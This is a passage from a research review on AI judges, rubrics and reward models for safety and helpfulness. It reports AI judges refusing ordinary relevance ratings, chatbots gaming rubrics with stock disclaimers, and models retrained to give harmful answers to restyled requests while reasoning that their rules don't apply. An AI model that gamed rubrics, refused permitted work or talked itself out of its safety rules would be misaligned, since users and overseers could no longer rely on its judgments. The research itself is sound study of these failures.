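Small differences between judges can reverse a verdict when two responses have similar scores. On the six exam questions for which the source published no rubric, the judges' average scores for different answers had a standard deviation of only 0.043, compared with at least 0.22 on the others. The judges disagreed about as much on these six as on most other questions, but the answers' average scores were so close that the disagreement could more easily change which answer ranked higher.

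Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, offer a way to estimate both effects from the same verdicts. They had panels of judges compare pairs under the original conditions, then with changes such as a stricter rubric, a rubric that put evidence first, or the two answers in the opposite order. If p is the probability that judge j prefers response A in pair i under condition c, then

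log(p / (1 − p)) = aⱼqᵢ + bⱼ + δ_c + κⱼ_c + noise

Here q is how strongly the panel prefers A, a is how closely the judge follows the panel, and b is the judge's general tendency to pick A. The effect of the new condition consists of δ, the shift shared by all the judges, and κ, the extra shift for one judge.

Suppose aq is 0.4 and b is 0, so the judge has a 60% chance of preferring A under the original rubric. If a strict rubric has a δ of −0.6 and no judge-specific effect, the left side falls to −0.2 and the probability to 45%, so the judge is now more likely to prefer B even though neither response has changed.

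However, this model could miss the effect of a safety rubric, because δ is the same for every pair and either response can be labeled A. If a stricter rubric favors the safer response, and that response is A in half the pairs and B in the other half, the shifts cancel out and δ is close to zero. If the safer response were labeled A in every pair, δ would estimate how far the rubric moved verdicts toward safety.

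Ba and colleagues used sensitivity to these changes, along with two measures of uncertainty, to predict which majority verdicts were wrong. On LLMBar, a panel of five judges was wrong on 37.1% of all pairs and 23.8% of the half with the lowest predicted risk. Because the risk score combines several signals, this result doesn't show how much rubric sensitivity contributed.

Sometimes the judge matters much more than the instructions. *JudgeSense* (2026) gave three Claude models identical prompts asking whether documents were relevant to searches about COVID-19. Sonnet refused to answer 24.7% of the time, Opus 5.1% and Haiku never. Rewording a prompt could also change whether a judge answered at all, so a study that drops refusals may miss part of the effect it is measuring. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found that judges trained to have different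 characters gave different scores to the same stories.

Developers' specifications are a harder test of a shared rubric than exam questions. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests whether models follow these documents, notes that OpenAI's includes both explicit safety limits, such as avoiding extremist content, and subjective traits, such as empathy. We expect judges to agree more on the explicit limits. For a 2025 stress test of specifications, Anthropic wrote scenarios in which values conflicted, many of them between helpfulness and harmlessness. Models had distinct refusal patterns, and refused more often in scenarios involving child grooming than across all scenarios. This is evidence about how models respond to such conflicts, but it doesn't establish how often judges would agree about the responses.

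### Chatbot Arena users and AI judges on refusals

An AI judge trained to refuse harmful requests may rate refusals higher than the users who receive them do. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) tested this on 49,938 response pairs that users had compared on Chatbot Arena. GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judged the same pairs using a standard prompt and could declare a tie.

Pasch sorted the responses with a classifier that was 88% accurate. In an ethical refusal, the model declines a request because it might be harmful, illegal or inappropriate. In a technical refusal, the model declines because it lacks some ability or information, such as live news. The table gives the percentage of wins, losses and ties for each kind of response.

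| Response | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were, but they lost about equally often under both. The difference is in the ties, which users called far more often than the AI judges did on every kind of response, so the raw win rates exaggerate the disagreement.

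Counting each tie as half a win gives a fairer comparison. Ethical refusals then score 28.5% with users, 40.5% with GPT-4o and 34.5% with Llama. Technical refusals score 35.5% with users, 34% with GPT-4o and 28.5% with Llama. Users still prefer technical refusals and both AI judges prefer ethical ones, so Pasch's main finding holds. But the gap between users and judges is much smaller than the gap between 8% and 31%.

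Pasch also controlled for the length of each response, its similarity to the prompt and whether the opposing response was a refusal. With these controls, an ethical refusal lowered a response's chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 12 when GPT-4o judged and 23 when Llama judged. A technical refusal lowered it by 20, 20 and 29 points, respectively. GPT-4o's penalty for technical refusals was therefore similar to users', but its penalty for ethical refusals was much smaller.

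Pasch suggests that the judges absorbed their developers' safety goals during training, but acknowledges that the study can't identify the cause. Users and judges also differed in other ways. The users had written the prompts and wanted answers, while the judges lost nothing when a model refused. The judges had written instructions, but users applied their own standards. People who visit a site for comparing chatbots may also be testing the limits of what a model will do, so a refusal could disappoint them even if they thought it was appropriate.

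Testing GPT-4o with two different prompts would help separate these explanations. One prompt could ask which response the person who wrote the request would prefer, and the other which response is more responsible. If GPT-4o's verdicts on ethical refusals moved close to users' verdicts under the first prompt, the original instructions would explain much of the gap. If they barely moved, GPT-4o's training would be a more likely cause.

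### Reward models that read the rules

An ordinary reward model's score, r(x, y), depends only on the prompt x and the response y, so changing its rubric usually means collecting new labels and training again. A configurable reward model also takes the written rules c as an input:

score = r(x, y, c)

Response A can now score higher than B under one set of rules and lower under another, without contradiction or retraining. ArmoRM's gate also changes its weights, but only in response to the prompt, so a developer can't instruct it to be stricter.

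Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026), in *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, built such a model for safety. It takes a conversation, the last response and a list of safety categories, each with a description of what is allowed. It returns a safe or unsafe label and a score between 0 and 1.

Most safety datasets label each response under one fixed policy, so a model trained on them can do well without using the policy text. To prevent this, Jiang and colleagues reused real conversations from BeaverTails and another dataset but changed the policy. They used a language model to generate a new category that a safe response would violate, and adding that category to the policy changed the response's label to unsafe. Removing the categories that an unsafe response violated could change its label to safe.

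They also wrote stricter and more lenient versions of the same category. A horror story that describes severed body parts might be unsafe under a rule against all gore but safe under a rule that bans only more serious kinds of violence. Let s be the logarithm of the model's predicted odds that the response is safe. The training penalty is meant to be

−log σ(s_lenient − s_strict − m)

where σ is the logistic function and m is a margin. (The paper prints the two scores in the opposite order, which would reward higher safety scores under stricter rules and is presumably a typo.) This is the Bradley-Terry penalty with the usual roles changed. Instead of comparing two responses under one rubric, it compares two rubrics for one response. If s is 2 under the lenient rule and 0 under the strict one, with a margin of 1, the penalty is 0.31.

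Rules rewritten to form a series from strict to lenient sometimes allowed or banned the wrong things, and a classifier didn't always flag fewer responses as the rules became more lenient. Jiang and colleagues therefore kept a pair of versions only if they were statistically confident that the stricter one caught more than 95% of the responses that the lenient one caught. They inspected 100 of the remaining pairs by hand and agreed with the intended order in 85.

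The finished model had F1 scores of 94.6% on CoSApien and 75.8% on DynaBench, two benchmarks with changing safety rules. F1 combines the share of flagged responses that are unsafe with the share of unsafe responses that the model flags. The gap between the benchmarks suggests that following new rules is still unreliable in harder cases. Jiang and colleagues report that chatbots trained with the model balanced helpfulness and safety better than those trained with existing alternatives.

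The written rules change only the safety score. A developer who also wants helpful answers still needs a trade-off rule to combine the two. With w as the weight on safety, H as helpfulness and S as the configurable safety score, a simple version is

total = (1 − w)H(x, y) + wS(x, y, c)

Suppose the safety weight w is 0.5, and responses A and B have helpfulness scores of 0.9 and 0.5. Under a lenient policy, their safety scores are 0.8 and 0.9, so A wins by 0.85 to 0.70. Under a strict policy, A's safety score falls to 0.2 while B's stays at 0.9, so B wins by 0.70 to 0.55. The developer could also have reversed the verdict by keeping the lenient policy and raising w above 0.8.

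### Helpful and misleading rubrics

A scorer that follows its rubric closely will also follow a bad one. In *C2*, Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) gave AI judges rubrics made up of yes-or-no questions. They sampled five rubrics for each pair of responses and had GPT-5 rate how well each rubric captured the user's intent and separated the right response from the wrong one. They tested two judges on 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric and one poor one.

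| Rubric | Judge based on Qwen3-8B | Judge based on Tulu3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0% | 50.3% |
| Random | 62.4% | 48.3% |
| Rated high | 74.7% | 58.5% |
| Rated low | 49.3% | 39.6% |

The Qwen judge was 25.4 percentage points more accurate with good rubrics than with poor ones. Since the pairs were the same, its verdict must have changed on at least a quarter of them. The random rubrics barely mattered on average, which fits the finding that most rubrics the models wrote for themselves hardly changed a judge's confidence.

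These figures are good evidence that a rubric can change a verdict, but they may overstate how much a developer could gain by writing a better one. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly by how well they distinguished the chosen response from the rejected one, and a developer scoring new responses has no label showing which one is preferred.

Generated rubrics can make a judge model less accurate, even one trained to use them. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested Rubric-ARM-8B, a system in which one model writes a rubric for each prompt and another, the judge, applies it. On RewardBench, the judge was right 85.46% of the time without the rubric and 79.37% with it.

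Kawabata and Sugawara train the judge to reject misleading rubrics. They generate 16 rubrics for a pair of responses and measure how each changes the judge's probability of picking the labeled winner. Suppose that probability is 60% without a rubric. A rubric that raises it to 80% counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 30% counts as misleading. One that lowers it to 55% is neither, because the judge still picks the labeled winner. They use the most helpful and most misleading rubrics to train both a rubric writer and a judge. The judge first assesses whether a rubric is reliable and, if it isn't, judges the pair without one.

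With this training, the Qwen judge reached 87.8% accuracy on RM-Bench, which tests whether judges favor substance over style. A judge trained on the same preferences without rubrics reached 81.3%, and letting that judge write its own rubrics made no difference. Average accuracy over four benchmarks rose from 74.7% to 78.5%.

This approach treats the label as correct, whereas Jiang and colleagues' model treats the rules as correct. The difference matters if a developer wants a safety rubric to overturn a label. Kawabata and Sugawara trained on UltraFeedback, whose labels don't account for safety. If a safety rubric led the judge to prefer a refusal over a dangerous answer that UltraFeedback labeled "chosen", their method would treat the rubric as misleading and train the judge to reject the rubric. That would be useful if the rubric were a mistake, but it would work against a developer who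 had changed the rules deliberately.

### Training with different judges

A chatbot trained on a judge's scores can learn to satisfy the wording of a rubric without meeting its purpose. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it analyzed went to things a response should contain, such as facts, disclaimers and formatting, and only 8.6% to things it should avoid. After training, models scored much higher on the first group, but their scores on the second stayed flat or fell. The melatonin answer, for example, might satisfy a safety criterion by adding a stock disclaimer without changing its advice.

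Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, studied what happens when a second judge rewards behavior that the first one penalized. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, to follow a short constitution. Its five rules covered avoiding harm, being honest, not gaming evaluations, and preferring American companies and certain cheeses. The model learned from documents and example answers, then from reinforcement learning with a judge that scored how well each answer followed the constitution. After this training, it almost always chose the listed cheeses and the American companies, which the original model rarely did.

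Next, they used a helpfulness judge to reward full answers to harmful requests, but only when the requests were rewritten in a particular style. The training still penalized harmful answers when the same requests were written in plain language. They also put the original model, which had not learned the constitution, through this second stage.

On new requests in the rewritten style, the original model's rate of seriously harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% after 60 training steps. The models that had learned the constitution reached 60% at that point, but by 120 steps their rate was close to the original model's. When Khursheed and colleagues kept the constitution judge for some of the other prompts during the second stage, the harmful-answer rate still reached 65% by step 120.

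The rule against harm doesn't seem to explain the slower start, because a model trained on a constitution without that rule was slowed about as much. Changing the reasons given for the rules also made little difference. Models had overlapping rates of harmful answers whether they learned the rules with no explanation, learned that the constitution required the rules, or learned that the rules served American interests. Reminding the models of their constitution after the second stage didn't bring the rate of harmful answers close to its original level.

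The experiment shows that a later reward can override a rule the model had learned, at least for requests in the rewarded style. On plain harmful requests, the original model's rate of harmful answers barely rose. The results don't directly compare a constitution judge with a helpfulness judge, because the judges were used one after the other and scored different prompts. A direct comparison would train two copies of the same model on identical prompts, one with each judge.

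The constitution did affect how the models justified their harmful answers. The models trained on it gave 92% of their harmful answers after reasoning that their rules didn't cover the request, for example because the item was "just a small weapon". The original model, after the same second stage, reasoned this way before 34% of its harmful answers.

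## Whether reward models measure a single quality

Developers design ordinary reward models to output one number for each response, but that number may reflect more than one property. Similarly, a student's grade average combines subjects such as math and history, so two students with the same average can be good at different subjects.

A reward score may be a similar mixture. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2024) examined a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, that was trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. They had GPT-4 Turbo tag the conversations for 19 features, then estimated how much each feature changed the score when the others stayed the same. Harmless text scored 2.09 points higher than harmful text, on a scale from about −8.5 to 6.2. Helpfulness, eloquence and a positive tone also raised the score. An earlier version,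 not yet trained on Anthropic's labels, scored harmless text 0.85 points lower than harmful text and rewarded eloquence more.

This score therefore responds to several properties, and training changed how much they count. The shared neurons in Tanwar and Atanasova's mixed models, which could push safety verdicts either way, support the same conclusion. But someone could reply that harmlessness, helpfulness and eloquence are all signs of one deeper quality, so the answer depends on what "a single quality" means.

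### Three versions of the claim

The strongest form of the single-quality view is that every response has a true quality, which better scorers estimate more accurately. Few researchers say this outright, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that ordinary practice assumes something like it. Developers treat disagreement between annotators as error and expect the combined labels to recover the true preference.

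A weaker claim is that responses have several qualities, but these are so closely correlated that one number loses little information. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) assumes that labels are a proxy for overall quality and that better responses tend to improve on many criteria at once. However, its mathematical analysis requires only that the label's covariances with the criteria have a positive sum. If the covariances with helpfulness, correctness and safety are 3, 2 and −1, the sum is 4, even though safer responses tend to be rejected.

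Developers who ask annotators for one overall verdict assume that the annotator has already weighed usefulness against risk, so the label contains the right trade-off and the reward model only has to learn it.

The three versions make different predictions.

| Version | Agreement between scorers | Repeated labeling | Conflict pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | Rises toward 100% as scorers improve | Errors average out, and every competent group reaches the same verdict | Skilled scorers agree on the winner |
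| Correlated criteria | High even between a helpfulness scorer and a safety scorer | A small amount of disagreement remains | Rare, or close calls |
| Overall judgment | High among people giving overall verdicts | People repeat their own verdicts | Most people make the same trade-off |

Noise can bring the overall agreement rate down to the same level under all three, so conflict pairs and repeated labels are more informative.

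### Where one number works well

Some of the best evidence for a single score comes from HelpSteer2, an NVIDIA dataset with about 10,000 prompts and two responses to each. At least three annotators rated each response from 0 to 4 for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024). *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) added the annotators' overall preferences for the same pairs. The difference between the two responses' helpfulness ratings correlated with the overall preference at 0.90.

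NVIDIA also trained one reward model on all five ratings and another on helpfulness alone. The helpfulness model did slightly better on RewardBench, at 93.0% compared with 92.4%. It picked the right response in 94.6% of the safety pairs, although safety was not one of the ratings. Tanwar and Atanasova's helpful models, by contrast, almost never preferred a refusal to a dangerous answer. The starting model probably explains much of the difference, because NVIDIA started from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to be both helpful and safe. NVIDIA's reward model may have inherited a trade-off that it would not have learned from the helpfulness ratings alone.

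The 0.90 correlation could also come from annotators wanting their answers to match, since they rated both responses for helpfulness just before choosing between them. Even so, they consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues had also removed the 10% of tasks with the widest disagreement, which may have included some where annotators weighed the criteria differently.

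Evidence from individual users also favors a shared score. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reanalyzed PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,400 people rated up to four chatbot responses to each of their own prompts. A model trained on pooled ratings correctly ordered 65.8% of response pairs from conversations it had not seen. Adding information about the individual improved accuracy by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model improved it by 1.11.

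In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) invited 530 of the participants back about two years later to compare chatbots. Training a chatbot on each person's own ratings gave only a marginal gain over training it on everyone's. If people's standards differed radically, and past ratings captured those differences well, we would expect personal ratings to help more.

If reward models measure a true quality, good scorers should also converge. In *RoPoLL* (2026), the scores of 13 AI judges had an average correlation of 0.71 on UltraFeedback but only 0.49 on HelpSteer2. The paper links the higher figure to UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels, but those labels can't directly affect how closely other judges agree. A better explanation seems to be that UltraFeedback's responses vary widely in quality, and judges agree more easily when one answer is very good and another is very bad. Even perfect convergence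 would not prove that judges had found the true quality, because they could share a bias.

### Correlated ratings and the halo effect

In HelpSteer2, helpfulness ratings correlated at 0.94 with correctness, 0.50 with coherence, 0.18 with complexity and 0.06 with verbosity. Squaring these correlations shows that correctness predicts almost 90% of the variation in helpfulness, while verbosity predicts less than 1%. A single score could replace helpfulness and correctness with little loss of information, but it couldn't replace all five ratings.

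The best available figures for UltraFeedback come from *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (Tsoi and Dönmez, 2026), which reports correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between helpfulness and the other three aspects. However, the paper used ArmoRM to score new responses instead of correlating GPT-4's original scores, and ArmoRM's heads share a backbone, which could inflate the correlations considerably. For the older HelpSteer dataset, the correlation between helpfulness and coherence was 0.91 in ArmoRM's scores but 0.63 in the human ratings reported in *HelpSteer* (2023). Part of this gap exists because human ratings contain more random error, which lowers correlations.

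Neither dataset includes safety ratings. *Evaluating LLMs' Effectiveness on Real-World Consumer Device Repair Questions* (2026) includes them for 11,892 answers about fixing devices. Safety had a rank correlation of 0.63 with practicality but only 0.10 with correctness. The low correlation with correctness is plausible, since someone following accurate instructions for opening a power supply can still be electrocuted.

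A correlation also depends on which responses are in the sample. Chen and colleagues compared the average ratings of the 21 chatbots in PRISM and found that perceived qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety had an average correlation of 0.92. A better chatbot tends to do better at everything, but when it answers the same question twice, the more helpful answer can still be the less safe one.

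The halo effect can make qualities look more closely related in ratings than they are. The psychologist Edward Thorndike described the effect in 1920, and *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) explains that an overall impression influences ratings of separate attributes. For instance, an annotator who likes an answer's confident tone might also rate it more accurate and safer.

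Suppose an annotator adds the same overall impression to two ratings. If ρ is the true correlation between the qualities, and v is the variance of the impression relative to the variance of each quality, the correlation between the ratings is

r = (ρ + v) / (1 + v)

assuming the impression is unrelated to the true qualities. If helpfulness and safety have a true correlation of −0.2 and v is 1, the ratings will have a correlation of +0.4. The halo has turned a mild conflict into apparent agreement.

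In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) looked for this effect in AI models grading student essays. When a model gave all its sub-scores in one response, the sub-scores were more alike than the essays' estimated quality could explain. Asking for each sub-score separately halved the effect. Sunkavalli found no credible evidence that the effect was larger in the models than in trained human graders, so human ratings may have the same problem.

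HelpSteer2's annotators rated all five attributes for each response, so their overall impression of a response could have raised some of the correlations between attributes (a halo effect). Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 assess UltraFeedback's aspects separately, which should reduce this effect, although the same confident tone could still influence every assessment. Researchers could test for a halo effect by having different people rate each criterion. The correlations between those ratings would be lower partly because of ordinary noise, so researchers would also need to measure how closely two people agree on the same criterion.

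### Reversals behind a high correlation

Even without a halo, a high correlation can hide complete disagreement on a small set of pairs. Suppose 95 of 100 response pairs have one response that leads by 2 points on both helpfulness and safety. In the other five, one response leads by 2 points on helpfulness and trails by 2 on safety. If the leads are evenly split between the first and second response, the correlation between the two gaps is

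r = (95 × 4 − 5 × 4) / (100 × 4) = 0.90

A scorer that measures only helpfulness and one that measures only safety would agree on 95% of the pairs but disagree on all five conflict pairs.

Tsoi and Dönmez also counted how often two ratings in a dataset favored different responses, leaving out ties.

| Rating compared with helpfulness | Correlation | Pairs with different winners |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer, correctness | 0.98 | 2.7% |
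| HelpSteer, coherence | 0.91 | 6.7% |
| UltraFeedback, instruction following | 0.88 | 16.4% |
| UltraFeedback, honesty | 0.85 | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback, truthfulness | 0.81 | 19.2% |

The UltraFeedback correlations and reversals are roughly consistent. If the score gaps on two criteria follow a joint bell curve centered on zero, the share of pairs with different winners is arccos(r)/π, where r is the correlation between the gaps. For a correlation of 0.85, that is 17.7%. The close match with the table may be partly luck, because the correlations come from ArmoRM's scores of new responses and the reversals come from the original ratings. Many of the reversals are probably close calls, in which GPT-4 gave one response an extra point for honesty and the other an extra point for helpfulness.

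For helpfulness and safety, the correlation can be strongly negative. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) scored responses to prompts from Anthropic's data with a helpful and a harmless reward model. The two models ranked only 26.0% of response pairs in the same order, and their scores had a rank correlation of −0.65. The results for BeaverTails were almost identical. UltraFeedback's agreement with ArmoRM's safety head was 45.2%, which falls between these figures and the high correlations among UltraFeedback's own aspects.

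Other criteria also conflict. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) split a reward model's preferences into many components and measured which components mattered for different kinds of response. The weights for storytelling and humor had a correlation of about 0.87, but those for scientific rigor and ordinary chat had a correlation of −0.46. Many other pairs were almost uncorrelated.

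Treating the criteria as correlated is therefore a good approximation for correctness and helpfulness in HelpSteer2, but a poor one for helpfulness and harmlessness on prompts that invite harm. A single average over a mixed dataset doesn't show a developer which case applies.

### Plural values and better in what respect

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a developer could make a chatbot reflect different values when people disagree about how to settle conflicts. An Overton-pluralistic chatbot presents the full range of reasonable answers. A steerable one adopts a particular perspective when asked. A distributional one gives each answer about as often as people in a chosen population would.

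A single reward score is most obviously unsuited to distributional pluralism. Suppose 60% of people would answer a risky question and 40% would decline. A distributional chatbot would answer 60% of the time. But if the score favors answering, reinforcement learning pushes the chatbot toward answering every time, though the penalty for drifting from its starting model works against this.

A model is easier to steer toward a perspective if the reward model also takes that perspective as an input. An Overton-pluralistic answer, which covers several views, could win even under an ordinary score if annotators preferred such answers. A developer would still need to check that the method worked. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a model may change its answer when given a perspective without representing that perspective faithfully.

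In a chapter of *The Oxford Handbook of Value Theory*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that a comparison needs a "covering consideration", meaning the respect in which one thing is better than another. Asking whether a hammer is better than a spoon makes little sense until someone specifies the task. Likewise, detailed instructions for picking a lock may be better for satisfying the user and worse for preventing burglary. Labels that favor different responses for these different reasons don't contradict each other.

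Chang calls two values incommensurable if no common scale can measure them both. For example, we can't tell from a helpfulness score of 3 and a harm score of 2 which matters more. But options that involve incommensurable values can still be comparable. Justice and mercy may have no common scale, yet Chang judges that a state policy of proportional punishment contributes more to political legitimacy than a parking officer's decision not to write a ticket.

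Chang's argument doesn't rule out a single reward score. A developer could ask annotators which response would do more good overall, explain what that includes and train a reward model on their answers. A score is harder to defend if the annotators were answering different questions. The resulting ranking may follow the Borda count, but nobody meant to compare the responses by their average win rate across unrelated questions.

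People make reasonable overall judgments without a formula. Annotators can weigh helpfulness against risk, much as someone choosing an apartment weighs the rent against the commute, but two sensible people can still reach different conclusions. Some of the MultiPref raters who gave a pair identical criterion scores picked opposite winners overall.

Chen and colleagues found stable differences of this kind in PRISM. On average, people favored longer responses, with a weight of 0.23 on length and a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If the weights follow a bell curve, about 9% of people would prefer the shorter response, other things being equal. People also differed in how much they penalized refusals.

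These differences were hard to measure for any one person. Estimates from two halves of a participant's conversations had an average correlation of only 0.02. Participants had a median of six conversations, and simulations gave similarly low correlations even when real differences existed. The small amount of data per person may partly explain why personal information improved predictions so little.

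An overall judgment can also measure something other than what the developer intended, such as which answer someone likes now rather than which will serve them best over time. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues trained chatbots on people's ratings, and the chatbots became more verbose, flattered users more and did more to form a relationship with them. People rewarded these traits in short conversations, but the researchers worry about their long-term effects.

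### Labels without a stable preference

Some labels may reflect an annotator's lack of a settled preference rather than a difference in values. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this by comparing ratings that the same person gave to nearly identical content. In PRISM, the ratings differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 136 of 683 comparisons (20%).

In 44 of those cases, the prompt, response and model were identical. One person rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases as "non-attitudes", in which the person probably had no real preference to report. In another 14, they thought the person had constructed a preference on the spot, based on whatever seemed important at the time. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a genuine but unsettled view.

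Preferences between responses may be more stable than these ratings suggest. PRISM participants often rated several responses side by side, so the same plain greeting could deserve 100 next to three failed responses and 50 next to a better one. Asking people to compare the same two greetings again would avoid this problem.

Ghafouri and colleagues also used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. For three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. Because there were only three pairs, the percentage may not apply to other wording. The researchers also acknowledge that preferences are probably stable when one response is clearly better.

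Less consistent annotators tended to give lower harm ratings, and removing them reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels toward leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale could produce part of this pattern. Removing inconsistent annotators might then remove lenient annotators as well as careless ones.

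The *SEAL* audit found signs of noisy labels in Anthropic's data. The later version of OpenAssistant's reward model disagreed with the human label on 26% of pairs, even though it had trained on that dataset. Both the earlier and later versions disagreed with the label on 18% of all pairs, and only the later version disagreed on another 8%.

Revel and colleagues also used GPT-4 Turbo's helpfulness and harmlessness tags to choose a winner in each pair. This choice matched the human label on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model agreed with the label, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. Because GPT-4 Turbo and the reward model were developed separately, their agreement suggests that some of the labels were mistakes, though they could also share a bias toward certain kinds of answer.

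In 73% of the pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's tags gave no reason to prefer either response. Yes-or-no tags can't separate two answers that are both helpful, but to different degrees, so the 73% figure overstates how often the responses were equally good. But when the researchers checked pairs by hand, they also found that the responses in many of them were hard to tell apart, so the labels on those pairs may be little more than guesses.

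The audit can't show how many of the other disagreements involve values. According to the paper, GPT-4 Turbo's rule for conflict pairs puts helpfulness first, but the preferred response in its example is the less helpful and less harmful one. Some apparent labeling mistakes could be conflict pairs that the annotators settled the other way, depending on which rule the researchers used.

### Separating noise from values

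To separate noise from stable differences, researchers can compare how often people repeat their own verdicts with how often they agree with others on the same pairs. Let s be the rate at which people repeat themselves and b the rate at which two people agree. If everyone makes independent errors at the same rate, two people with the same settled verdict will agree at rate s, and two with opposite verdicts will agree at rate 1 − s. The share of comparisons between people whose settled verdicts differ is therefore

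d = (s − b) / (2s − 1)

If people repeat their own verdicts 80% of the time but agree with others only 60% of the time, d is one-third, and random noise can't explain the gap. If both rates are 60%, d is zero and the disagreement looks like noise. The formula breaks down when s, the rate at which people repeat their own verdicts, is close to 50%, because they have no settled verdicts to compare.

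Differences in skill can also produce a high d, so researchers should calculate d separately for conflict pairs and for pairs with a known correct answer. If d is high only for the conflict pairs, differences in values are the more likely cause.

Timing also matters, because people who judge a pair again after five minutes may remember their first choice, which would make s too high. Asking people about their general preferences can't replace having them judge the same pair again. In PRISM-X, 92% of participants said that the preferences they had stated about 22 months earlier still held, but someone can keep valuing safety and still give inconsistent verdicts on particular responses.

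Rewording the prompt or swapping the order of the responses can reveal other kinds of instability. None of these tests will detect annotators who each interpret a word consistently but differently from one another. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" might mean informative to one person, supportive to another and practical to a third. Giving everyone the same definition should reduce that disagreement. If people then give the same criterion scores but still repeatedly choose different winners, they most likely weight the criteria differently.

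Most existing data can't support these comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because the more widely used preference datasets rarely include two ratings of the same response by the same person.
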